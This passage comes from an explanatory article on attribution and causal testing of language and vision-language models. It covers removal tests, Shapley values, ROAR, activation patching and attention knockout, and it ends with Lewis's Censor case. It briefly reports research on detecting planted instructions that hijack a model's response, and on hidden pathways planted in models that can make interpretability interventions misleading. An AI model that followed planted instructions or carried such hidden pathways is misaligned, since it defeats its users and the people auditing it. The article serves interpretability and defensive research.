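3. Calculate the probability p of the original response given each version, and convert it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit the linear formula with a method called LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero.

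In one ContextCite example, 32 calls were enough for 98 sentences because only two of the sentences mattered much. In theory, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to k log n, where k is now the number of parts that matter. The method can also find planted instructions. It ranked the planted instruction first in 90 of the 91 cases where one took over Llama-3-8B's response.

Keeping the answer fixed can hide the document's effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. If the tester scores only the sentence about his age, the document may appear to have no effect, because the model can work out the age from the year it has already written.

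### When two documents contain the answer

Suppose a model has two documents, A and B, and let v now be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model fails when it has neither document. The table shows A's score in four situations. The last row comes from fitting the linear formula, without LASSO, to all four combinations of documents.

| Score for document A | Only A matters | Either suffices | Both are needed | Only B matters |
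|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (loss when only A remains) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear surrogate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If either document suffices, A raises v from 0 to 1 when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which also averages 0.5. B gets the same score as A in both cases.

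Leave-one-out therefore gives a redundant document the same score as a useless one. A tester who deleted every document that scored 0 would delete both copies of the evidence and lose the answer. When both documents are needed, each scores 1, although there is only one correct answer to credit. Shapley values divide the credit properly but don't show whether either document is enough or both are needed. The linear surrogate doesn't show this either, but its predictions are off by 0.25 for every combination in both middle columns, which indicates that the formula doesn't fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the fit on a few combinations not used in the fitting.

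With two documents, leave-one-out and sufficiency together distinguish all four situations. Another option is to calculate the interaction between the documents directly:

v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

The interaction between two parts is −1 if either suffices and +1 if both are needed. An input with many parts has too many possible interactions to test one by one. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method for finding the ones that matter among more than 1,000 parts, but the method can fail if more than a few interactions matter.

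More copies make the problem worse. If five documents all contain the answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, but a linear surrogate fitted to random removals gives each only 0.06. A random removal drops all five only once in 32 tries on average, so a tester who makes 32 tries has about a 36% chance of never seeing the answer change.

Researchers disagree about how a method should treat copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) duplicates every agent in a team and considers it reasonable for identical agents to receive equal credit. In one redundant case it reports, the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* treats splitting credit across copies of a passage as a flaw in a method. The right choice depends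 on the purpose. Equal shares make sense for paying the publishers of five articles that report the same fact. But they could mislead someone who wants to know which fact produced the answer, because five articles with 0.2 each would all rank below an unrelated one with 0.3. In that case, grouping the copies and removing them together is better.

### Cheaper methods for long inputs

Even n + 1 calls can be too many for a long document. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by testing groups of sentences before individual ones and by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *TracLLM* (2025) narrows the search in long contexts, such as those with 200 passages, by discarding unpromising passages early. If a method like this tests groups by removing them, it can discard a group whose information also appears elsewhere.

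Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of calls doesn't have to grow with the length of the input at all. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, using a number of calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the output to be "stable", which roughly means that it changes smoothly as the tester fades out parts of the prompt. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the tester needs access to the model's internals. So far the evidence from real models comes from a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, which is much smaller than the models most people use.

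### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these methods assume that removing a part only takes information away. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the classifier switched to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. An attribution method would give those patches a high score, although the black squares caused the change rather than the loss of anything the patches had shown.

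Deleting text can also introduce new information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. Their classifier was 76.7% accurate on ordinary photographs, but when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier on photographs altered in the same way, and it was 63.5% accurate. The altered photographs evidently still contained most of the useful information, and the first classifier had failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

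ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of attribution methods based on this result. The tester removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new classifiers from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. A good method should cause a larger fall than a random ranking. The basic gradient methods that Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than random, and only two ways of combining many noisy gradient maps clearly did better.

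The retrained classifiers may use pixels that the original one ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as measuring which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and also acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is removed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that attribution methods produce. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because a blurred map marks more compact areas. On photographs of birds, retrained classifiers were still 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model, so a good ROAR score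 may partly reflect the shape of the removed area.

Current remedies try to make the altered input more familiar, or to correct the model's response to it.

Realistic infilling replaces the missing part of an input with something plausible. For pictures, a second model paints in the gap. For text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that replaces words with another language model's predictions. Infilling may restore the evidence that was removed. In a photograph of a table laid for dinner, for example, the second model may fill a gap beside the plate with another fork, so the tested model's answer stays the same even if it had relied on the original fork.

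Resampling takes replacements from real data and averages the model's outputs over many of them. Averaging reduces the influence of any single strange replacement, but each additional draw requires another model call. If the tester ignores the rest of the input when drawing replacements, they may not fit. For example, a patch of one patient's lung may end up in another patient's chest scan. Choosing only replacements that fit brings back the risk of restoring the evidence the tester meant to remove.

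Training a model on masked inputs makes them part of its training distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) added a copy of each training example with most of its words randomly removed and its label unchanged. Their models became much more robust to missing words. This method suits developers who plan for it from the start, but testers can't apply it to a finished commercial model. The explanations also apply only to the model trained this way.

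Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They measure bias by how far random masking shifts the mix of predicted classes, then fit a linear correction that brings predictions on masked inputs closer to those on the originals. On eight medical datasets, this often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model, although retraining worked best for brain scans. However, a mask sometimes hides the tumor itself, which makes a shift towards "healthy" reasonable. The correction still pulls the prediction towards the original one, so it may remove some real dependence on the input along with the bias.

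None of these remedies is reliable enough to use alone. A tester who can't retrain the model can try two different kinds of replacement and check whether the results agree. As in a swap test, it also helps to include a control, such as masking an equally large area of empty background in a scan.

### Attention and gradients

Attention weights and gradients take much less computation because the tester can calculate them without altering the input. Attention weights determine how much each position in a language model draws on each other position as the model processes a prompt. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change with a very small change to the input. Neither involves running the model on a different input, so at best they predict the result of doing so.

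Attention weights and gradients can both be misleading about which part of the input mattered. After a few layers, the model's representation at each word's position also contains information from other words, so heavy attention to that position doesn't show that the word itself mattered. Gradients can miss an important feature when the output has leveled off. Suppose a feature has strength a, between 0 and 1, and the model's confidence is 2a up to a maximum of 1. At a = 1 the gradient is zero, but removing the feature would reduce confidence from 1 to 0.

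DeYoung and colleagues compared rankings from attention, gradients and LIME with random rankings. These are the average comprehensiveness scores on four of their datasets, where a higher score means that removing the top words reduced the model's confidence more:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
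| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| e-SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, attention was barely better than chance at predicting which words would affect the output when removed. LIME had an advantage because it ranks words by removing them, as the test does, but the effect of removal is what a tester wants to predict. Attention sometimes agreed far better with the words people had highlighted as evidence. An attention heat map can therefore look convincing and still be wrong about which words affected the model's output.

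Those models were small by current standards, but later results are also mixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes better use of attention by training a method that uses it to predict the effects of real removals. The trained method can be reused on new documents, whereas a linear surrogate must be refitted for each one.

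### Recent tests on documents and images

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, on three open models. They wrote six-passage contexts for 1,987 cybersecurity questions, then measured how much of the context's benefit a model kept with only the highest-ranked passages and how much it lost without them. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest preserved all of the benefit, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. Those passages were therefore sufficient but not fully necessary, as in the two-document case where either document suffices.

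Trinh and colleagues then trained the models on the material behind half of the passages and ran the methods again. The new rankings scored between 0.34 and 0.56 for similarity to the old ones, where 1 means identical. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3, so some of the methods' new rankings had little in common with their old ones. Three of the four methods also gave generally lower scores after the training. When they adapted the methods to identify which passages the models already knew from training, the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

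They treat the lower scores as a failure, because a passage still supports the answer even if the model already knows the fact. But if removing the passage would no longer change the answer, a low score is an accurate report of counterfactual dependence. The mistake would be to discard the passage as irrelevant. (The model's own knowledge then acts as a backup cause, which "Answers that would have been the same anyway" discusses.)

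Results in the same study also varied between models. Removing the passage that ContextCite ranked highest on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, lowered the response's log probability by 64 for Llama-3-8B and 62 for Qwen3-8B. Removing *AttriBoT*'s top-ranked passage lowered it by 39 and 100. Exact leave-one-out always finds the single passage whose removal has the largest effect, so *AttriBoT*'s approximation must often have failed to rank that passage first on Llama.

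Evaluations of vision-language models mostly use deletion and insertion. *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports deletion scores on a normalized scale of the model's confidence in its response, where lower is better. With up to 30% of the image deleted, raw attention scored 0.72. Attention rollout, which combines attention across a network's layers, scored 0.90, so the regions it ranked highest mattered less. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested its own method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of three collections. On one collection of captioned photographs, its deletion score was 5.5% lower than the next best method's when 5% of the pixels were deleted, but only 2.6% lower when 30% were deleted. Song and colleagues' results with blurred maps are a reason to be cautious about margins this small.

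*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares its method with seven others on Qwen3-VL-8B across six benchmarks, keeping each response fixed, including the reasoning before the final answer. One version of the test ranks only the image tokens, and another ranks image and text tokens together. The joint version matters because a map of the image alone always marks some region as most important, even if the model took its answer from the question.

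Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Saliency-R1* inserts regions into a blank picture and *GLIMPSE* into a blurred one, while *DEX-AR* (2026) replaces deleted pixels with the average color and deletes up to 90% of the image. *DEX-AR* also treats a higher deletion score as better, the reverse of the usual convention. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) masks no more than 30%, on the grounds that with larger masks the result starts to depend mostly on how strange the picture looks.

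## Following the input's effect through the model

The tests so far change a model's input and compare its outputs. A tester with access to the model's internals can also keep the input fixed and change something the model has computed from it. This can show where the model holds information from an image at each stage, and whether the answer depends on the information there.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

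A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer updates all of them. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the prompt, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Attention is divided among heads, each of which can draw on different positions. In most models, attention at a given position can use information only from that position and earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the last position's final hidden state.

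Suppose a prompt contains an X-ray followed by a question. The information from the X-ray starts at the positions of the image tokens. To affect the answer, it has to reach the last position, either directly or through the question's tokens. ("Answers that would have been the same anyway" covers what happens when one of these routes fails.)

### Direct and indirect effects

Any hidden state along the way may be a mediator, an intermediate state through which the input affects the output. Let x be the original input, x′ the contrast input, and M(x) the mediator's value when the model runs on x. Then Y(x, M(x′)) is the output when the model runs on x but the tester gives the mediator the value it would have had under x′. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of this idea to language models, follows Judea Pearl's definitions. In their simplest form,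 they are:

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

For example, let x be an X-ray of clear lungs, x′ an X-ray that shows fluid, and Y the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the lungs contain fluid. The mediator is the set of hidden states at the image positions halfway through the model.

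| Input | Mediator's value comes from | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.1 |
| fluid | fluid | 0.9 |
| clear | fluid | 0.7 |
| fluid | clear | 0.2 |

The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Changing only the mediator gives an indirect effect of 0.6, and changing everything else gives a direct effect of 0.1. These add up to 0.7. The remaining 0.1 is interaction, because changing the mediator has a larger effect when the rest of the model is also processing the X-ray with fluid. In that case, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, an increase of 0.7 instead of 0.6.

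Some researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" for the 0.7. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the two versions differ only in where they put the interaction. With the larger figure, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) prefers it for that reason. With Pearl's version, the effects are guaranteed to add up only in linear models, and neural networks aren't linear. Anyone comparing figures from two papers therefore needs to check which version each uses.

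### Activation patching

Activation patching measures these effects by copying an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a state from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. For the X-rays, the steps are:

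1. Run the model on the source input, the X-ray with fluid, and save the hidden states at the chosen layer and positions.
2. Run it on the target input, the clear X-ray, and record the output.
3. Run it on the clear X-ray again, but overwrite the chosen states with the saved ones and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

The tester usually repeats this for many layers and positions. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, summarize each result as a restoration score:

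restoration = (patched − target) / (source − target)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's result. In the example, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Patching in the other direction, from the clear X-ray into the run with fluid, gives (0.2 − 0.9) / (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.875. Scores can also be greater than 1, or negative if the patch moves the output away from the source's result.

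The two directions provide different evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a state into the run that lacks a behavior tests whether the state is sufficient to restore it. Copying a state from that run into one that has the behavior tests whether the original state was necessary. Suppose the model answers "yes" only if two separate states both indicate fluid. Copying one of them into the clear run then does nothing, while replacing either one in the fluid run removes the "yes". If either state alone is enough, copying one into the clear run produces the "yes", but replacing only one in the fluid run does nothing, which is the same problem as when two documents contain the answer. A tester who patches in only one direction can therefore miss states that matter.

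In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked every attention head in several language models both ways to measure how much the direction matters. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On another task, with less similar prompts, the correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium. They proved that the interaction disappears when the effects of the mediator and of everything else add together. Otherwise, its possible size shrinks as the two inputs' internal states get closer. This is another reason to prefer pairs of images that differ in only one respect.

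A high restoration score also doesn't show where the model computed the answer. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Copying only the neuron's value into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that value already reflects all the earlier computation. Copying only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. In the extreme case, copying the last position's final hidden state reproduces the source's prediction in any model, so doing so provides no information about how a particular model works.

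### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions. An attention head gives a weight to each position it can attend to, and the weights add up to 1. The tester sets the weights on the blocked positions to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first position changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The tester then measures how far accuracy falls.

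Patching tests whether a state carries the difference between two inputs, while knockout tests whether the model works without a connection. They are roughly the internal equivalents of a swap test and a removal test, and they can give different results. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a head that gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions, both of which hold the value 1, so its output is 1. Blocking one position raises the other's weight to 1, and the output stays the same. Replacing one value with 0 without changing the weights would lower the output to 0.5. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes the more general point that a component's measured importance depends on what else remains available. A knockout also doesn't remove information the model has already copied to other positions.

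Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used both methods on two versions of LLaVA and one of InternVL. They paired each photograph with a copy from which editing software had removed an object. They kept only pairs where the models recognized the object in the photograph but didn't report it in the copy, which excluded cases where the rest of the scene was enough to suggest it. Preventing later tokens from attending to the object's tokens did the most damage in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to later layers of InternVL. Patching one attention head at a time, on 50 of the images, identified the same regions, mostly layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

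### When the model stops needing the image

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* uses knockout at different stages of an answer, mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking the answer's positions from reading the image caused no observed loss of accuracy. Blocking the question's positions from reading the image reduced accuracy, unless the block applied only to later layers. The model evidently collected the necessary image information while processing the question.

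When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, accuracy fell if the answer's positions had no access to the image. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction itself wasn't the cause. On real photographs, reasoning step by step didn't improve accuracy, but it made the model more dependent on continued access to the image.

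The researchers then tested whether text could replace that access. Adding a list of every object's color, shape and location removed the loss on the counting questions, but the same list without the colors, which the questions were about, did not.

The most informative experiment has two turns. The model's first reply names the quarter of the picture that contains, say, the only red triangle. The next question asks how many blue objects are in the same quarter, so the model needs colors that the first reply didn't mention. In each response, the researchers blocked access to the image either just before the model wrote the first color it needed or after it had written enough to determine the count. Earlier blocking reduced accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and later blocking caused no overall loss.

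Swapping the stored image states gave the same pattern. The swap made the model more likely to give the recolored image's count at the earlier point, for both alternative counts, but not at the later point. At the earlier point, the control swap, with a color changed in a different quarter, changed accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

A natural explanation is that the written colors become a new mediator, so the image determines the words and the words determine the count. A tester who blocked the image only at the end could wrongly conclude that the model had never used it. But the model has also done more computation by the later point and may already have computed its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Editing the written colors would help distinguish them ("Testing citations and written reasoning"). The result also comes from one model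 and fewer than 100 simple, computer-generated pictures.

But the words don't seem to be the only record of the image. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer but varied whether the question's positions could read the image. They then blocked the rest of the answer from reading it.

| Source of the first 64 tokens | Could the question's positions read the image? | Accuracy before the block | Accuracy after the block |
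|---|---|---|---|
| Run with access | yes | 87% | 81% |
| Run with access | no | 80% | 66% |
| Run without access | yes | 83% | 67% |
| Run without access | no | 69% | 33% |

The block reduced the model's performance more than twice as much when the question's positions had been unable to attend to the image, even though the words were the same. The hidden states for those words must therefore have made some difference, but the experiment doesn't show which states were responsible.

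### Calling a blue banana yellow

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states to see whether models that call a blue banana yellow fail to encode the color or encode it and then override it. They tested ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors, each paired with a version in the ordinary color.

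They first measured how far apart a model's hidden states were for the two versions of each picture. On average, the distance was about as large when the model later answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 across the models. A probe, a simple classifier like those in *Mirage Probes*, could also identify the color from early layers about equally well in both cases. The failures therefore don't seem to come from a lack of visual information. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a probe could often recover an animal's true number of legs when the model gave the usual number.

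A probe shows only that information is present, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching to test whether the model relied on it. They copied hidden states from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one, using 100 pictures for each of nine models. This is how often the answer changed from the visible color to the usual one:

| Positions copied | Answers that changed to the usual color |
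|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image positions only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The figure for all positions is less informative than it looks. Once every hidden state at a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the later layers have nothing else to work from, so the model must give the next word it would give for the yellow banana, whichever layer the tester chooses. The comparison between positions is more useful because it shows that, at the chosen layers, the information about color was still mostly at the image positions. A tester who patched only the last position, as is common with text-only models, could have concluded that these layers didn't matter.

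The patching also doesn't explain the failures, because it changed answers that had followed the image into answers that didn't. The evidence that the models encode the color and then override it comes mainly from measurements of hidden states, which are correlational. An attempt to correct the errors gave some further support. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for unusual and ordinary colors and added it at every position. This and a more selective version improved three models' accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. InternVL2 improved the most, from 83.6% to 87.4%, but about three quarters of its errors remained.

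### Calling a strawberry blue

Lietzow and colleagues studied the opposite mistake. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked, "What color is a strawberry usually?" The correct answer is "red". The models gave the usual color at least 91% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recolored ones, because they often reported the color in the picture. This mistake would look like a success in a swap test that checked only whether the answer changed with the image.

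To find out how models answer from background knowledge, the researchers kept the picture fixed and changed whether the question asked for the visible color or the usual one. They used only examples where the model answered both versions correctly, and patched states at the last position from each version into the other. About 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network.

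Lietzow and colleagues then set the output of the heads that promoted the switch to zero. Between 68% and 96% of correct answers about the usual color changed to the visible color, but at most 7.5% of answers about the visible color changed. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from background knowledge.

The choice of contrast explains part of this result. Only the question changed between the two runs, so patching was bound to favor heads that respond to the question. When the researchers changed the picture and kept the question fixed, removing the heads they found changed 1.8 to 40.6% of answers about the visible color. That is still below the 68 to 96%, but for some models the gap is much smaller. They also repeated the original procedure on stranger pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand. The same pattern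 appeared in all five models, although each had only 17 to 33 usable pictures and the difference wasn't statistically significant for LLaVA.

Patching the last position worked here but had little effect in the blue banana case, probably because the two teams patched at different depths in the network. In Lietzow and colleagues' models, the last position began to determine the answer between 52% and 76% of the way through the layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose their layers by the point where the visible color overtakes the usual one, which was as early as 36% of the way through in one model. If a tester patches the last position too early, later layers can read the color from the image positions again.

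### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, followed a different kind of information, the location of an object in a picture. They asked ten open models which quarter of the picture contained the object, with options A to D. For each quarter, they averaged the hidden states at the word naming the object. They took the difference between two quarters' averages, multiplied it by five, and added it to the hidden state at that word. If the answer shifted towards the new quarter more often than after a random change of the same size, the location information was affecting the answer.

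The intervention had almost no effect in the first few layers, although earlier research had found the location information there. It affected answers only in middle or deeper layers. When the models were told to answer with just the letter, the effect was largest in Janus-Pro-7B, where the intervention moved answers to the new quarter 32.5 points more often than a random change did. Information can therefore be present in one layer but have no detectable influence on the answer until several layers later.

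The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt said "Let's think step by step", the same change at the object's word had almost no immediate effect on the preferred letter in eight of the ten models. When the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the change affected the preferred letter in all ten. Wang and Xu measured these preferences before the models had done any reasoning, so the weak effect doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning makes the answer independent of the picture. In three models, they also measured the preference just before the letter that ended the reasoning, and the change did favor the new quarter there. When they let models write out full answers, steering them towards the wrong quarter reduced accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that could otherwise do the task with step-by-step reasoning.

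A similar intervention could test the idea in *Mirage Probes* that some mirages come from a false image that the model forms internally. A tester could take one of that study's pairs of reworded questions, copy the state that the probe detects from the mirage-like run into the other run, and then swap the picture. If the answer no longer changed with the picture, the state would be a cause of the mirage and not just a sign of it. To check whether the state contained a false image, the tester could copy it into a run with a different question and see whether the same imaginary details appeared.

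### Choosing the pair, the position and the measure

Patching can find only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them may find where the model represents the person, but not the parts that detect a question about political leaders, because those do the same thing in both runs. If an X-ray with fluid is also brighter than the clear one, a state that carries only brightness can get a high restoration score, so the two inputs need to be chosen as carefully as in a swap test.

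A result of zero applies only to the layers and positions tested. In one set of pictures, Wang and Xu's intervention on InternVL3-8B moved answers by 11.2 points when applied at the object's word and by 45.5 points when applied at the last position, in a deeper layer. Testing only the object's word would have missed most of the influence.

The result also depends on the measure. Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, as it does in tests of outputs. With the step-by-step prompt, InternVL3-8B's preferred letter never changed at the object's word, but the raw score of the new quarter's letter rose by 0.42 more than it did with a random change. The restoration score varies with the scale used to calculate it. In the X-ray example, it is 0.75 from probabilities and about 0.69 from log odds, and neither figure is more correct.

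### Artificial internal states

Patching can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. After a patch, the image positions might represent a blue banana while the last position represents a yellow one. Multiplying a difference by five, as Wang and Xu did, may push a hidden state well outside its normal range. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that patching many of InternVL's heads made the correct answer less likely, and they suggest that some states from the two images were incompatible.

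*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that such unnatural states are common. They may be harmless if whatever is unusual about them doesn't affect the later layers. But they may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, in which case the patch produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention created an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the patched state and natural states, an obvious warning sign, did little to identify these interventions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two standard distance measures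 never scored above 0.62. On one task they did worse than chance, because the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine patches were.

Liu and Chen instead recommend looking at what happens after the patch. Their test limits each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

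The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B it was about 30% in one setting, but there the researchers had searched for an effective intervention while excluding the part of the state that normally carries the information. Searching for any change that produces the desired answer is riskier than copying a whole state, because the search can find an unnatural pathway.

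Attention knockout and zeroed heads also create unusual conditions, since no ordinary prompt stops question tokens from attending to the image tokens in the context. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* acknowledges this and adds that zero loss doesn't show that the image information is absent or unused.

All these methods require access to the model's hidden states. The four studies of vision-language models that contradict, overlook or stop using an image tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the largest commercial models. The companies that build those models can run the same experiments, but a hospital that uses one through an online service can only change the prompt or the X-ray and compare the answers.

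## Answers that would have been the same anyway

Evidence can contribute to an answer even if the answer stays the same when a tester removes or changes that evidence. This can happen when there is a backup cause, which would have produced the same output if the actual cause had been absent. For example, a model may read a fact in a document that it would otherwise have recalled from training. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because the actual cause acts before the backup can. Lewis ended his 1980 paper with such a case, and he later argued against his own verdict on it.

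### The Censor

In Lewis's example, his eye works perfectly and the scene before it causes matching experience in the normal way. But a censor stands by to make sure he has exactly this experience. The censor does nothing as long as the scene causes that experience. If the scene were different, the censor would step in and give him the same experience some other way.

Lewis admitted that it is tempting to call this seeing. The case is just like ordinary seeing except for the censor, and the censor doesn't do anything. If the scene changed and the censor stayed idle anyway, his experience would change to match. He nevertheless classified it as veridical hallucination, for these reasons:

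1. The censor's idleness is an essential part of the process that produces the experience. Ordinary seeing involves no censor, so the two cases are less alike than they look.
2. If the scene were different, the censor would not be idle. It is therefore wrong to hold its idleness fixed when asking what a different scene would cause.
3. We don't generally hold such non-interventions fixed. Ordinary vision may be full of them, like a circuit of exclusive-or gates, in which each gate gives an output only if one input is on and the other is off. Nobody knows what people would experience if the scene changed and all these absences stayed in place.
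4. Seeing is a capacity to discriminate between scenes. With the censor standing by, Lewis has no such capacity, so the match between his experience and the scene is a lucky accident.

Lewis considered the last point decisive. It is also the easiest to dispute, because one could say that his eye still has the capacity and the censor only prevents him from using it.

### The reply by Bruce Le Catt

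Two years later, the same journal published a reply by Bruce Le Catt, who called the Censor "a clear case of seeing" and reported that most people he had consulted agreed. Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* explains that Le Catt was Lewis's cat. Aeon's *Forging Philosophy* (2023) identifies Lewis as the real author and dates the journal's correction to 2017. Both verdicts therefore came from Lewis, and according to *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, in 1986 he rejected the theory he had published under his cat's name.

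Le Catt keeps Lewis's verdicts on the wizard and the light meter. The Censor case differs from those two because the visual process responds properly at every step, and would produce matching experiences for many different scenes if nothing interfered. Le Catt therefore looks for dependence between the steps.

Let S₀ be the actual scene, I₀ an intermediate stage that it causes, such as a signal in the optic nerve, and E₀ the resulting experience. A different scene, S₁, would normally cause I₁ and then E₁. Early in the process, a monitoring signal branches off and keeps the censor idle if the scene is the right one. Any intervention would come later, after the intermediate stage. Two things are then true:

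- If the scene had been S₁, the intermediate stage would have been I₁.
- If the intermediate stage had been I₁, the experience would have been E₁.

This is stepwise dependence, in which the output depends on an intermediate state and that state depends on the input, even if the output does not depend on the input overall. In this case the output does not depend on the input overall, because if the scene had been S₁, the censor would have intervened after I₁ and caused E₀.

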